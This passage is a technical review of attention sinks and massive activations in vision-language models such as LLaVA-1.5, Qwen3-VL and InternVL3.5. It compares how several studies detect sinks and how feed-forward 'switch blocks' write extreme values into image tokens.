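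The two kinds of sink may not always have their extreme values in separate dimensions. Choi and colleagues repeated their analysis on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines SigLIP with Qwen2-7B. SigLIP's spike is in dimension 1076 and is present from the first encoder layer, whereas CLIP's develops partway through. The sinks from the encoder again entered the language model with the largest norms. By layer 4, however, they also had extreme values in dimension 458, one of Qwen2-7B's own sink dimensions, as did the sinks that formed in the language model.

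Choi and colleagues showed this for a single image, so it is unclear how common it is. Still, it means a token can be abnormal when it leaves the encoder and later also acquire the language model's signature, a large value in dimension 458. That value would show that the language model had acted on the token, but not that the token had been normal before.

### The dispute over attention

Fan and colleagues accept that LLaVA-1.5-7B has sinks from both the vision encoder and the language model. When they compared the image tokens entering the language model with its vocabulary, the sinks from the encoder were closest to the word fragment "igh", and those from the language model were closest to "jav". But they report that a high norm in the encoder does not lead directly to high attention in the language model, which "largely disregards" the encoder's sinks. They conclude that the image tokens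 with heavy attention come from the language model's own processing rather than from the encoder.

This directly contradicts Luo and colleagues, but Fan and colleagues don't report how much attention the encoder-born sinks receive, so it is difficult to know what "largely disregards" means in practice. They do report a figure for another group, which they call dead tokens. These make up about 30% of image tokens, look nearly the same in every image and together receive less than 8% of the attention.

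The three groups of researchers also identified encoder-born sinks differently:

| Study | Criterion in CLIP | Encoder layer | Tokens per image | Attention in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Norm above 100 | Second-last | 3–5 | 1.13% per token, against 0.15% for ordinary tokens |
| Choi and colleagues | Dimension 650 at 60 or more | Second-last | 2.6 | Well above ordinary tokens |
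| Fan and colleagues | Norm above 75 | Last | Not reported | Low, with no figure |

The difference between the norm cut-offs of 75 and 100 probably does not explain the disagreement. Most ordinary tokens have norms below 60, and Luo and colleagues found that moving the cut-off between 80 and 120 made almost no difference. Within the same layer, both cut-offs should select nearly the same tokens.

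The choice of layer could matter more. Fan and colleagues applied their cut-off to CLIP's last layer, but LLaVA-1.5 takes its image vectors from the second-to-last. They also found that the norms of dead tokens rise sharply from about layer 21 of the encoder's 24 layers. Their cut-off could have included some dead tokens, which receive little attention and would lower the average. However, they report that their high-norm tokens all belonged to one tight cluster, so the cut-off is unlikely to have included many dead tokens.

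Another possibility is that the researchers compared different quantities. If Fan and colleagues looked at the total attention to each group, the sinks from the encoder would seem unimportant, because together they receive only about 4.5% of the attention within the image. But there are only a handful of these sinks, so each receives on average about seven times the ordinary amount.

Luo and colleagues have the stronger case on attention per token, which they measured while the model generated its answers. Choi and colleagues measured it from the last token of the prompt, at every layer and on different images, and also found that both kinds of sink received much more attention than ordinary tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, sinks from the vision encoder received even more than those from the language model. Fan and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing the same measurements for their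 tokens.

Luo and colleagues also infer from the attention figures that sinks from the vision encoder significantly affect the model's output. Attention alone cannot show this, because the sinks could be no-ops, which receive attention without changing the output. Fan and colleagues deleted these tokens without lowering average accuracy, while Luo and colleagues found that the model could answer some kinds of questions from these tokens alone. Neither result depends on resolving the dispute over attention.

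### Newer models and mixed cases

Sinks from the vision encoder may be less common in newer models. Fan and colleagues found the same clusters of repetitive tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B as in the 7B version, which also uses CLIP. They found no such clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, and suggest that newer encoders produce more varied tokens. These encoders may still produce high-norm tokens, because Fan and colleagues looked for similarity, not high norms. But their result is consistent with the weak effect that Luo and colleagues found in InternVL2.5-4B.

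The encoder also seems to influence which tokens become language-model-born sinks. The language model may produce the extreme values in these tokens, but the encoder and projector have already made them recognisable. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, they already have raised values in other SigLIP dimensions, such as 192 and 833, and they enter the language model with norms between those of ordinary tokens and encoder-born sinks. They count as language-model-born only because their values in dimension 1076 stay below the cut-off. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, their norms are ordinary, but Fan and colleagues found that their cosine similarity across images is already above 0.95 before the first language-model layer.

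## Which measurement identifies a sink, and which models have one

Kang and colleagues call an image token a sink if its concentration ratio is at least 20. That rule selects seven or eight of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but nearly all image tokens in most other models. So many tokens cannot each take a disproportionate share of attention, so the rule must be detecting something other than sinks in those models.

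### The ceiling on the concentration ratio

The concentration ratio, φ, compares a token's largest sink-dimension value with the overall size of the same token. Ngnawé and colleagues set it against a magnitude ratio, Ψ, which follows Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation and compares the value with the whole layer:

$$\Psi(x_i)=\frac{\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}|x_i[d]|}{\operatorname{median}_{j,k}|x_j[k]|}$$

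The median covers every dimension $k$ of every token $j$ in the layer. A value counts as a massive activation if Ψ is at least 1,000 and the value is at least 100.

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, all with the value 1 except for one sink dimension, and the layer's median is also 1:

| Value in the sink dimension | Root mean square | φ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.06 | 20.8 | 22 |
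| 100 | 1.86 | 53.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 63.9 | 1,000 |

All three values pass the threshold of 20 for φ, but only the last is a massive activation. φ hardly rises as the value grows from 100 to 1,000, because the large value also increases the root mean square in the denominator. If $s$ is the share of the token's squared length in its largest sink dimension, then $\phi=\sqrt{Ds}$. Therefore φ cannot exceed $\sqrt{D}$, which is 64 here, and it reaches 20 when the share is only about 10%.

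LLaVA-1.5-7B shows the same pattern. In Kang and colleagues' clock example, the image sink token and BOS had almost the same φ. But Ngnawé and colleagues found that just after layer 2, the largest sink-dimension value was typically 168 on an image token and 1,320 on the text sink.

φ is still worth looking at because RMSNorm performs the same division before each attention step, so φ is close to what the attention heads receive. But attention also depends on how a token compares with the other tokens, which φ doesn't measure. If a sink dimension is high on every image token, they can all have a high φ without any of them standing out.

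### Why the threshold fails on other models

That seems to be what happens in Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video, audio and text. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) found that the threshold of 20 labelled most tokens in the model's deeper layers as sinks. When the model was asked whether a helicopter was visible, the supposed sinks included the tokens that showed the helicopter. Sun and colleagues' rule typically selected one token per layer.

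Yoo and colleagues traced the failure to the sink dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers, in at least 90 of 100 test sequences. The model's two sink dimensions, 458 and 2570, both met this test. Qiu and colleagues had found a similar overlap in the text-only Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Ngnawé and colleagues surveyed 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In 21 of them, the threshold of 20 selected between 83% and 100% of image tokens. It selected less than 2% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models and none in Janus-Pro-7B and Idefics3-8B.

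A higher threshold doesn't solve this. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, tokens with massive activations have a median φ of 47.0. In Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has no massive activations on image tokens, φ reaches 86.1. A threshold high enough to exclude every image token in the 72B model would therefore miss at least half of the massive-activation tokens in the 32B model. The 72B model has wider hidden states and so a higher maximum possible φ, but a threshold adjusted to each model's maximum still selected 26% to 99% of image tokens in the same 21 models.

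Ψ also doesn't account for other tokens' sink-dimension values. A threshold of 100 would select every image token in Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But Ψ has no upper limit, so researchers can set the threshold well above the values that ordinary tokens reach. A threshold of 1,000 selects at most 1% of image tokens in any model.

### Ten models with massive activations and fifteen without

With that threshold, ten of the 25 models had a massive activation on at least one image token in at least one photograph. The last column of the table shows a separate measurement, the share of the same photographs for which an image token became an attention sink while the model wrote a caption.

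| Model | Text-only base | Photographs with a massive activation | Photographs with an attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 34% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 76% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | 69.0% | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 61.7% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 52.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-32B | 46.7% | 41% |
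| InternVL3.5-4B | Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 12.7% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | under 1% |

The other fifteen models had none on any photograph. They are LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 7B and 72B, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL2-8B, Molmo-7B-D, GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, Janus-Pro-7B, PaliGemma 2-3B and Idefics3-8B.

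For most models, the exact threshold makes little difference to the grouping. The highest Ψ in any of the fifteen models without massive activations was 877, whereas each of the ten with them reached at least 5,278 on some photograph. The exception is LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in much of the research on image sinks. Its highest Ψ was between 500 and 1,000 on 294 of its 300 photographs (98%), so with a threshold of 500 it would have massive activations on all of those instead of none. Sun and colleagues offered "around 1,000 times the median" only as a loose definition, so LLaVA-1.5-7B falling just below it does not mean much.

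Ngnawé and colleagues also argue that no image token stands out in the fifteen models, because the highest Ψ is never more than about twice the second highest. This comparison can't detect several tokens that stand out together. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a photograph typically has four image tokens with a Ψ above 100, while the median image token has a Ψ of 4. Those four don't meet the strict definition of massive activations, but they are clearly unusual.

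The survey does not test sinks that arise in the encoder, because Ngnawé and colleagues excluded image tokens that entered the language model with a value of 100 or more in a sink dimension. The excluded tokens include three that Molmo2-8B's language model receives in every image, always at the same positions. Each has a value of around 45,000 in the sink dimension, compared with a layer median below 1. They also have extreme values in thousands of other dimensions, and their values change by less than 4% across the model's 36 layers.

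Rates differ by up to 87 percentage points between models built on the same text-only base. Qwen3-VL has the higher rate on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, while InternVL3.5 has the higher rate on Qwen3-8B. The models differ in their encoders, projectors, data and training, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Results for a single image are less reliable than results for a model. Ngnawé and colleagues reran 200 questions using a second software implementation of attention, which should give the same results apart from tiny rounding differences. In eight of the ten models, between 2 and 35 of the questions gained or lost a massive activation. No model lost all its massive activations.

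### Do massive activations and heavy attention coincide?

To measure attention separately, Ngnawé and colleagues averaged the attention each image token received across all heads and all text tokens after the image. They called a token an attention sink if it received at least 30% of the attention within the image in at least one of the deeper layers. The tasks were 200 yes-or-no questions about objects, 297 short-answer questions, and 300 captions.

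The two measurements agreed closely in nine of the ten models with massive activations. When the runs from those nine models were pooled, an attention sink formed in about 97% of runs with a massive activation and in less than 1% of runs without one. The sink was nearly always the token with the massive activation.

Molmo2-8B was the exception, with massive activations in every run but attention sinks in only 24% to 34%, depending on the task. This is probably because it usually has about seven massive activations per image, and at most three tokens can each take 30% of the attention. The sinks that did form were always on tokens whose massive activations arose inside the language model, and never on the three extreme tokens from the vision encoder.

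Attention sinks also formed in a few models without massive activations. LLaVA-1.5-13B had one for 50 of the 297 short-answer questions, PaliGemma 2-3B for 47 of the 300 captions, and Molmo-7B-D for 31 of the 300 captions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most-attended image token typically received about 7% of the attention within the image, which is 40 times an equal share among 576 tokens. It reached 30% in only one of 797 runs.

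Image sinks are also much less persistent than text sinks. Ngnawé and colleagues counted the heads, across all layers, in which a single token received at least 30% of the attention. The text sink reached this threshold in 49% to 98% of heads, depending on the model, while no image token reached it in more than 1.4% of any model's heads.

One intervention shows that massive activations and attention sinks can each occur without the other. Ngnawé and colleagues edited the ten models to stop massive activations from forming on image tokens. In Pixtral-12B, the edit eliminated the massive activations, but an attention sink still formed in all 200 test runs. The attention sinks disappeared in the other nine models, including InternVL3.5-8B, where massive activations survived the edit in a third of the runs.

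In their survey of ten models, Zhang and colleagues defined a sink differently, as an image token with at least 100 times the uniform share of attention. The more tokens an image has, the smaller the share a token needs to qualify. It needs 17% of the attention within a 576-token image, 3% in one of their V\* images, which is about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, and 0.8% in an HR-Bench image of 12,400 tokens. Image size may also change which models seem to have sinks. In Qwen3-VL-2B, sinks held 12% of the attention within the image on V\*, below the 15% that Zhang and colleagues required to count a model as having sinks, but 17% and 20% on the two HR-Bench sets.

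Even so, the two surveys agree on all five models they share, at least on V\*. Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B have both massive activations and sinks, and Qwen3-VL-2B has neither. The surveys differ on how common the sinks are. Qwen3-VL-8B had massive activations on only 12.7% of photographs, but an average of 3.9 sinks per V\* image. The V\* images are much larger, which lowers the threshold for counting a token as a sink and may also provide more candidate tokens. Running the same model on the same images at several sizes would test both explanations.

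Video may give different results again. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, attention from the last prompt token to the video rose sharply at layer 31. Most of it went to a few tokens, generally the first in a frame. These had much larger norms than the rest of the sequence and peaked in dimensions 318, 1874 and 1819, as did a text sink in the system prompt.

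Ngnawé and colleagues found no massive activations in two close relatives, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The sink dimensions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B are also 318 and 1874. This result is compatible with that of Suharitdamrong and colleagues, because they did not compare the values with the layer's median and Ngnawé and colleagues tested only still images. A model without massive activations on photographs could still have them on video.

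### Six ways to detect a sink

Measuring attention is the most direct way to find sinks, but it does not explain why a token becomes one. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the tokens themselves that predicts which image tokens pass their attention test. They first confirmed that the sinks did not depend on the question. When they replaced each V\* question with a generic prompt, the old and new sets of sinks in the later layers overlapped by 73% to 92%.

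They then compared six properties in the seven sink-bearing models. Three were sizes: the norms of the token's hidden state, value and key. The fourth was how much the token's attention scores varied between question tokens. The other two compared the direction of the token's key with that of the text sink's key. The more successful of these was the centred cosine:

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{\langle k_j-\bar k,\;k_{t^*}-\bar k\rangle}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_{t^*}-\bar k\rVert}$$

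Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_{t^*}$ is the key of the text sink, and $\bar k$ is the average key of all image tokens. Subtracting the average removes what the image keys have in common. Zhang and colleagues computed the score for each set of keys in a layer, then averaged the results.

The table gives each property's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher on that property than a randomly chosen non-sink image token. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%.

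| Property | Mean AUC over seven models | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Large hidden-state norm | 80.1% | 25.0% |
| Small value norm | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| Small key norm | 77.4% | 49.0% |
| Little variation in attention scores | 78.4% | 65.0% |
| Cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Centred cosine with the text sink's key | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Only the centred cosine worked in every model. The hidden-state norm reached at least 99% in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral-12B, but only 25% to 93% in the three Gemma-4 models, whose sinks have ordinary norms.

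Zhang and colleagues associate the hidden-state norm with Kang and colleagues, but the norm differs from the concentration ratio φ that Kang's group uses. Doubling every value in a hidden state doubles its norm and leaves φ unchanged. The comparison therefore does not show how well φ detects sinks, and it also omitted Ψ.

A score can also have a high AUC and still produce many false alarms, because sinks are rare. In an image with 3,300 tokens, a sink can score higher than 99% of the others and still rank below about 33 of them. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by taking as many of the top-scoring tokens as the image had sinks and measuring what share of them were sinks. For the centred cosine, this share was at least 95% in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral-12B, but 61%, 18% and 7% in the three Gemma-4 models. In Gemma-4, a high score makes a token more likely to be a sink but doesn't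 reliably identify one.

Some of the apparent errors come from the attention threshold. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about seven image tokens per image have a centred cosine above 0.5, and four of them are sinks by the 100-fold definition. The other three behave like weaker sinks, since they receive 10 to 100 times the uniform share of attention and their keys align just as closely with the text sink's.

In InternVL3.5-2B, one image token receives about 150 times the uniform share of attention at layer 7, but its centred cosine is −0.03. It no longer receives this much attention from layer 8 onward. Alignment with the text sink may therefore explain the persistent sinks but not every brief concentration of attention.

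### Editing the keys

To test whether the alignment causes the attention, Zhang and colleagues edited keys in four models on 20 V\* images. They worked at the layer where each model's sinks were strongest. In the first experiment, they removed the part of each sink's key that pointed along the text sink's key:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key, scaled to length 1. As a control, they removed a random direction instead. In the second experiment, they chose eight random image tokens, which had received almost no attention, and replaced their keys with the text sink's key. The control for this was a random key of the same length. The table shows the edited tokens' share of the attention within the image.

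| Model | Sinks before the edit | Text sink's direction removed | Random direction removed | Eight tokens with the text sink's key | Eight tokens with a random key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 0% | 66% | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0% | 74% | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 0% | 35% | 96% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 0% | 49% | 91% | 1% |

In Pixtral-12B, removing the direction reduced the sink's share only from 49% to 25%. Ordinary image keys in this model point away from the text sink's key, so a key with no component in that direction still scores higher than they do. The same edit turned ordinary tokens into sinks, raising their share from 0% to 56%. When Zhang and colleagues instead set the component to the median of all image keys, the sink disappeared. Whether an image token becomes a sink therefore depends on how well its key aligns with the text sink's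 key compared with the other image keys.

In these four models, alignment is necessary and sufficient for sink attention. The first experiment is more informative because its result was less predictable: the existing image sinks lost all their attention without this one direction. Attention weights depend on the match between queries and keys, so a token with the text sink's key should attract attention much as the text sink does. When Zhang and colleagues applied an edit similar to the first at every layer, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the text sink received much of the freed attention. They did not test LLaVA-1.5 in any of these experiments, or Gemma-4 in the two single-layer ones.

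A massive activation can give an image token a key that aligns with the text sink's key, provided that the token's values in the sink dimensions have the same signs and proportions as the text sink's. Gemma-4's sinks align with the text sink's key without massive activations, and how they do so is unknown.

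## How the language model writes the extreme values into image tokens

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured what each attention step and each feed-forward network in LLaMA-2-7B adds to the hidden state, and traced the massive activations to the feed-forward network of the second layer. The residual connections carry these values forward almost unchanged until the 31st layer, because the layers in between add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same dimensions. The feed-forward network of the 31st layer then cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

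Ngnawé and colleagues found the same pattern on image tokens. In each of the ten models with massive activations on image tokens, the feed-forward network of one layer, called the switch block, raises the value in the sink dimension from at most tens to thousands.

### How alignment becomes an extreme value

The output matrix of a feed-forward network, $W_{\text{down}}$, has one row for each hidden dimension. Ngnawé and colleagues call the row for a sink dimension the "writer". In the switch block, this row is usually an outlier. In the layer of Qwen3-8B that acts on image tokens, the writer can produce a value 22.9 times as large as any other row can.

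For an input $x$, the network adds this amount to sink dimension $d$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)_d=\sum_i w_{d,i}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

Here $w_{d,i}$ is entry $i$ of the writer, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, respectively. In LLaMA-2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a few entries of the writer are unusually large, and that for those entries $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged, so each of these terms is roughly the square of a single dot product.

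If SiLU changes nothing at all, the whole sum becomes a quadratic function of $x$, which a symmetric matrix can represent. For an ordinary dimension, no eigenvalue of that matrix stands out. For a sink dimension, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $v$ (scaled to length 1) determines the result:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)_d\approx\lambda\,(v\cdot x)^2=\lambda D\cos^2\theta$$

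where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $v$. The second step holds because RMSNorm gives every input a length of $\sqrt D$. The direction $v$ is the trigger direction. In LLaMA-2-7B, all the sink dimensions have nearly the same one, which explains why they rise together and in almost fixed proportions.

This approximation gives the same result for $x$ and $-x$. The real network does not, because SiLU turns large negative numbers into nearly zero. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore defined the trigger direction without the approximation:

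$$t=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\; s_d\,w_d^{\top}h(u)$$

In this formula, $w_d$ is the writer, $h(u)$ is the list of intermediate values that the network computes for an input in direction $u$, and $s_d$ is the sign of the extreme value, $+1$ or $-1$, measured in a real run. The trigger direction is the input direction that makes the network write the largest possible value of that sign. A numerical search of the model's weights found a direction that matched the eigenvector for the measured sign with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. The sign matters because the largest eigenvalue for the image tokens' switch block has the wrong sign in the Qwen-based models, so choosing the eigenvector by eigenvalue size alone would give the wrong direction.

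The quadratic rule also roughly predicts the size of the extreme values. The prediction for each switch block is the largest value it can write, multiplied by the squared cosine between the token and the trigger direction. The table compares this prediction with the value the block wrote. The measurements are medians over somewhat different sets of images.

| Model | Largest possible value | Cosine with the trigger direction | Predicted value | Measured value |
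|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37,895 | 0.40 | 6,063 | 6,736 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37,895 | 0.42 | 6,685 | 5,786 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79,635 | 0.28 | 6,243 | 6,092 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79,635 | 0.43 | 14,724 | 12,275 |

The predictions are within about 20% of the measurements. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the next-best aligned image token has a cosine of about 0.02, so the rule predicts a value of only 32. Because the rule squares the cosine, a moderate difference in alignment produces a much larger difference in the sink dimension.

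A token does not need a large value in the sink dimension before the language model writes an extreme one there. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) reports that the trigger directions it examined lean toward the dimensions with massive activations, but that only 3.1% of their squared length lies in those dimensions, with the rest spread over ordinary ones.

This type of feed-forward network produces massive activations efficiently, but attention layers can produce them too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of all its feed-forward networks. Its largest activation still reached 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, but the value built up over several layers.

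### The second layer of LLaVA-1.5

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens and BOS use the same switch block. Fan and colleagues measured how similar the image sinks that form in the language model are to BOS after each attention step and feed-forward network. The similarity began to rise in the first feed-forward network and the second attention step, then jumped after the second feed-forward network. The five image tokens most similar to BOS at that point remained among the most similar in later layers.

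Fan and colleagues then made the sink tokens skip the second feed-forward network, and report that this prevents the alignment with BOS. In their supplementary material, they describe the effect a little more cautiously, as a substantial drop in similarity. The tokens also received much less attention.

This test changes the early feed-forward networks, which Kang and colleagues suspected but did not change. Choi and colleagues also attribute these sinks to these networks, based on where and when the extreme values appear. Fan and colleagues measured similarity to BOS, not the values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, but those two dimensions dominate BOS after the second layer, so a token could hardly resemble BOS without extreme values in them.

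The quadratic rule can also explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B falls just short of the strict definition of a massive activation. Its largest image-token value after this layer is typically about an eighth of the text sink's. Under the rule, an image token needs only a little over a third of the text sink's alignment with the trigger direction to reach that value. Ngnawé and colleagues found at least one image token with a cosine of 0.2 or more to this direction in 73% of the photographs they checked.

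### A later switch block for image tokens

In most models with massive activations on image tokens, a different layer writes them. The table numbers the layers from 0, as Ngnawé and colleagues do, so block 16 is the 17th layer. The number after each model is the value its switch block typically writes into an image token.

| Text-only base | Layers | Switch block for text | Switch block for image tokens | Vision-language models |
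|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 6 | 16 | Qwen3-VL-4B (6,736), InternVL3.5-4B (5,786) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6 | 16 | Qwen3-VL-8B (6,092), InternVL3.5-8B (12,275), Molmo2-8B (13,544) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6 | 19 | InternVL3.5-14B (10,494) |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 6 | 43 | Qwen3-VL-32B (15,631), InternVL3.5-38B (8,423) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 5 (6 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B) | 38 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (3,919) |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 40 | 2 | 2 | Pixtral-12B (2,518) |

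In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, block 6 raises the text sink's value in dimension 2276 from 20 to 13,440. After that block, the largest value on any image token is only 5. Block 16 then writes about 6,000 into one image token.

Kang and colleagues suggested that one early network writes the extreme values into both text and image tokens. This fits LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, but not the other nine models. Those models use the same kind of mechanism and the same sink dimension for both token types, but a different layer, with a different trigger direction, for image tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger directions of blocks 6 and 16 are nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.057), so an input that fully triggers one block produces only about a third of a percent of the maximum response in the other, as the quadratic rule predicts.

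Image tokens fail to trigger block 6 largely because their norms are too large. Ngnawé and colleagues fed single vectors to the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B as the first token of a sequence. A text token enters with a norm of about 1, and the layers before block 6 add vectors with a combined norm of 20 to 34. Those additions therefore determine the token's direction, turning it toward the one that triggers block 6. An image token enters with a norm of about 40, so it mostly keeps its own direction. Only 0.5% of image tokens developed a massive activation in this test, but all of them did when the researchers shrank them to the norm of a text token.

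### What the text-only model already contains

The switch block for image tokens is already present in the language model before a vision encoder is connected. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the block's weights in each vision-language model with those in its text-only base. The writer was almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. The trigger direction also changed little, with a similarity of at least 0.990 in all but one model, where it was 0.938.

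The feed-forward network from the text-only base model, when applied to the vision-language model's image tokens, wrote values between 3,000 and 22,000 into the token that gets the massive activation in the vision-language model, and between 1 and 13 into the others. The text-only model's weights are therefore enough to write the extreme value if they receive a suitable token.

Ordinary text does not seem to trigger this ability. Across 100 text prompts, block 16 of Qwen3-8B never added more than 6.9 to the sink dimension of any token after the first. It is unclear why Qwen3-8B has such a block.

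To find out what the earlier layers contribute, the researchers ran the text-only base on hidden states from the vision-language model. They either started the base from the image vectors that enter the language model, or let the vision-language model process the image up to a certain layer and ran the remaining layers with the base. For images where the vision-language model produced a massive activation, the table shows how often the base produced one on the same token.

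| Vision-language model | Images | From the input vectors | From three blocks before the switch block | From one block before | From the switch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 114 | 0% | 4% | 48% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 25 | 0% | 8% | 76% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 0% | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89 | 0% | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| Molmo2-8B | 150 | 0% | 45% | 54% | 66% |
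| InternVL3.5-14B | 94 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78 | 0% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

InternVL3.5-38B had only three such images, and its base model reproduced the massive activation on none of them. Pixtral-12B's base model, by contrast, produces the massive activation on every image from the input vectors alone. Its switch block is the third layer, so there is little processing before it that multimodal training could change.

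Qwen3-VL-4B adds extra image features to the hidden states in its early layers and encodes positions in two dimensions, and its text-only base does neither. These differences could have affected the input test, so Ngnawé and colleagues ran the vision-language model's own language model without these additions. It still produced massive activations on 73% of images, though usually on a different token, while the base produced none under the same conditions. The difference must therefore lie in the language model's weights, which multimodal training had changed.

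The table also suggests that those changes matter in the last one or two blocks before the switch block. In eight of the ten models, the token has almost no alignment with the trigger direction until then. In Qwen3-VL-8B, its median cosine with that direction rises from 0.00 on entering block 15 to 0.22 on entering block 16, mostly because of block 15's feed-forward network. The base model's version of block 15 produces this increase on only 31% of images.

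Multimodal training can also move tokens away from a trigger direction. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has no massive activations on image tokens. But when Ngnawé and colleagues gave its input vectors to its text-only base, Qwen2-7B, the base produced massive activations on image tokens for 85% of images, in the layer where it normally produces them on text. When the vectors first passed through two layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the base produced none.

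The text-only model thus supplies the sink dimension, the writer and the trigger direction. The vision encoder, the projector and multimodal training together determine whether an image token reaches that direction, but these experiments do not separate their effects.

Ngnawé and colleagues also tried to predict from the base alone which models would have massive activations on image tokens. They used 13 bases to set two rules, which required the switch block for text to be block 4 or later and a middle layer to be able to write at least 65,677 into the sink dimension. When tested on two new bases, the rules correctly predicted no massive activations for InternVL3.5-1B but wrongly predicted them for InternVL3-14B, which had none on 300 images. Both rules also fail for Pixtral-12B, which has massive activations although its base satisfies neither rule.

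Part of the difficulty is that most base models have many layers that could write an extreme value. In the models based on Qwen3-32B, image tokens pass through 15 such layers before they reach block 43. Whether a token triggers one of these layers depends on the token's direction when it arrives, which the base model's weights do not determine.

### Dependence on the text sink

In the nine models where the image tokens' switch block comes later, the massive activation also depends on the text sink. In eight of them, the image token that will get the massive activation gives the text sink 5% to 33% of its attention before the text switch block and 51% to 79% after it.

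Ngnawé and colleagues blocked this attention from the layer after the text switch block up to the image tokens' own switch block. This suppressed the massive activation on at least 95% of images in six models, 85% in Molmo2-8B, and 75% in InternVL3.5-8B. It also suppressed it on two of the three images available for InternVL3.5-38B.

The proposed explanation is that blocking attention to the text sink redirects it to image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of the token's attention that went to image tokens rose from 26% to 93% in the first blocked layer. The value vectors it then read were about 3.6 times as large as the text sink's. Adding them changed the token's hidden state, and its alignment with the trigger direction fell to about zero. On this account, attending to the text sink allows a "no-op" that preserves the token's state until it reaches the switch block.

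The explanation is plausible, but the knockout is a large intervention that redirects more than half of the token's attention. Ngnawé and colleagues could test the explanation by discarding the freed attention instead of letting the softmax redistribute it. If the text sink only protects the token from other information, the massive activation should then survive.

In another test, after the text sink's own massive activations were set to zero, the image token kept its massive activation on 5% of images in InternVL3.5-14B, 35% in Qwen3-VL-4B, 82% in InternVL3.5-4B and 100% in Molmo2-8B. At least in the last two models, the image token's massive activation seems to depend more on the token being able to attend to the text sink than on the text sink's extreme values.

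### Which image tokens develop massive activations

The vectors that enter the language model already narrow down the candidates. For each image token $x_i$, Ngnawé and colleagues calculated how far it extends in the direction of the other image tokens' average, $m_{-i}$:

$$p_i=\frac{x_i\cdot m_{-i}}{\lVert m_{-i}\rVert}$$

A token's shared part is its norm multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the average, so it can be small because the token's norm is small or because its angle to the average is large.

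Massive activations tend to develop on the tokens with the smallest shared part. A small shared part predicted which tokens developed them with a median AUC of 0.893 over the ten models, compared with 0.850 for a small norm and 0.824 for an unusual direction. In the nine models with more than a handful of examples, the token with the massive activation was among the tenth of its image's tokens with the smallest shared part in 43% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance.

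To include 95% of the tokens that develop massive activations, the rule's cut-off must also include 28% of the others, or about 71 tokens in an image of 256. The shared part outperforms both the norm and the direction in only five of the ten models.

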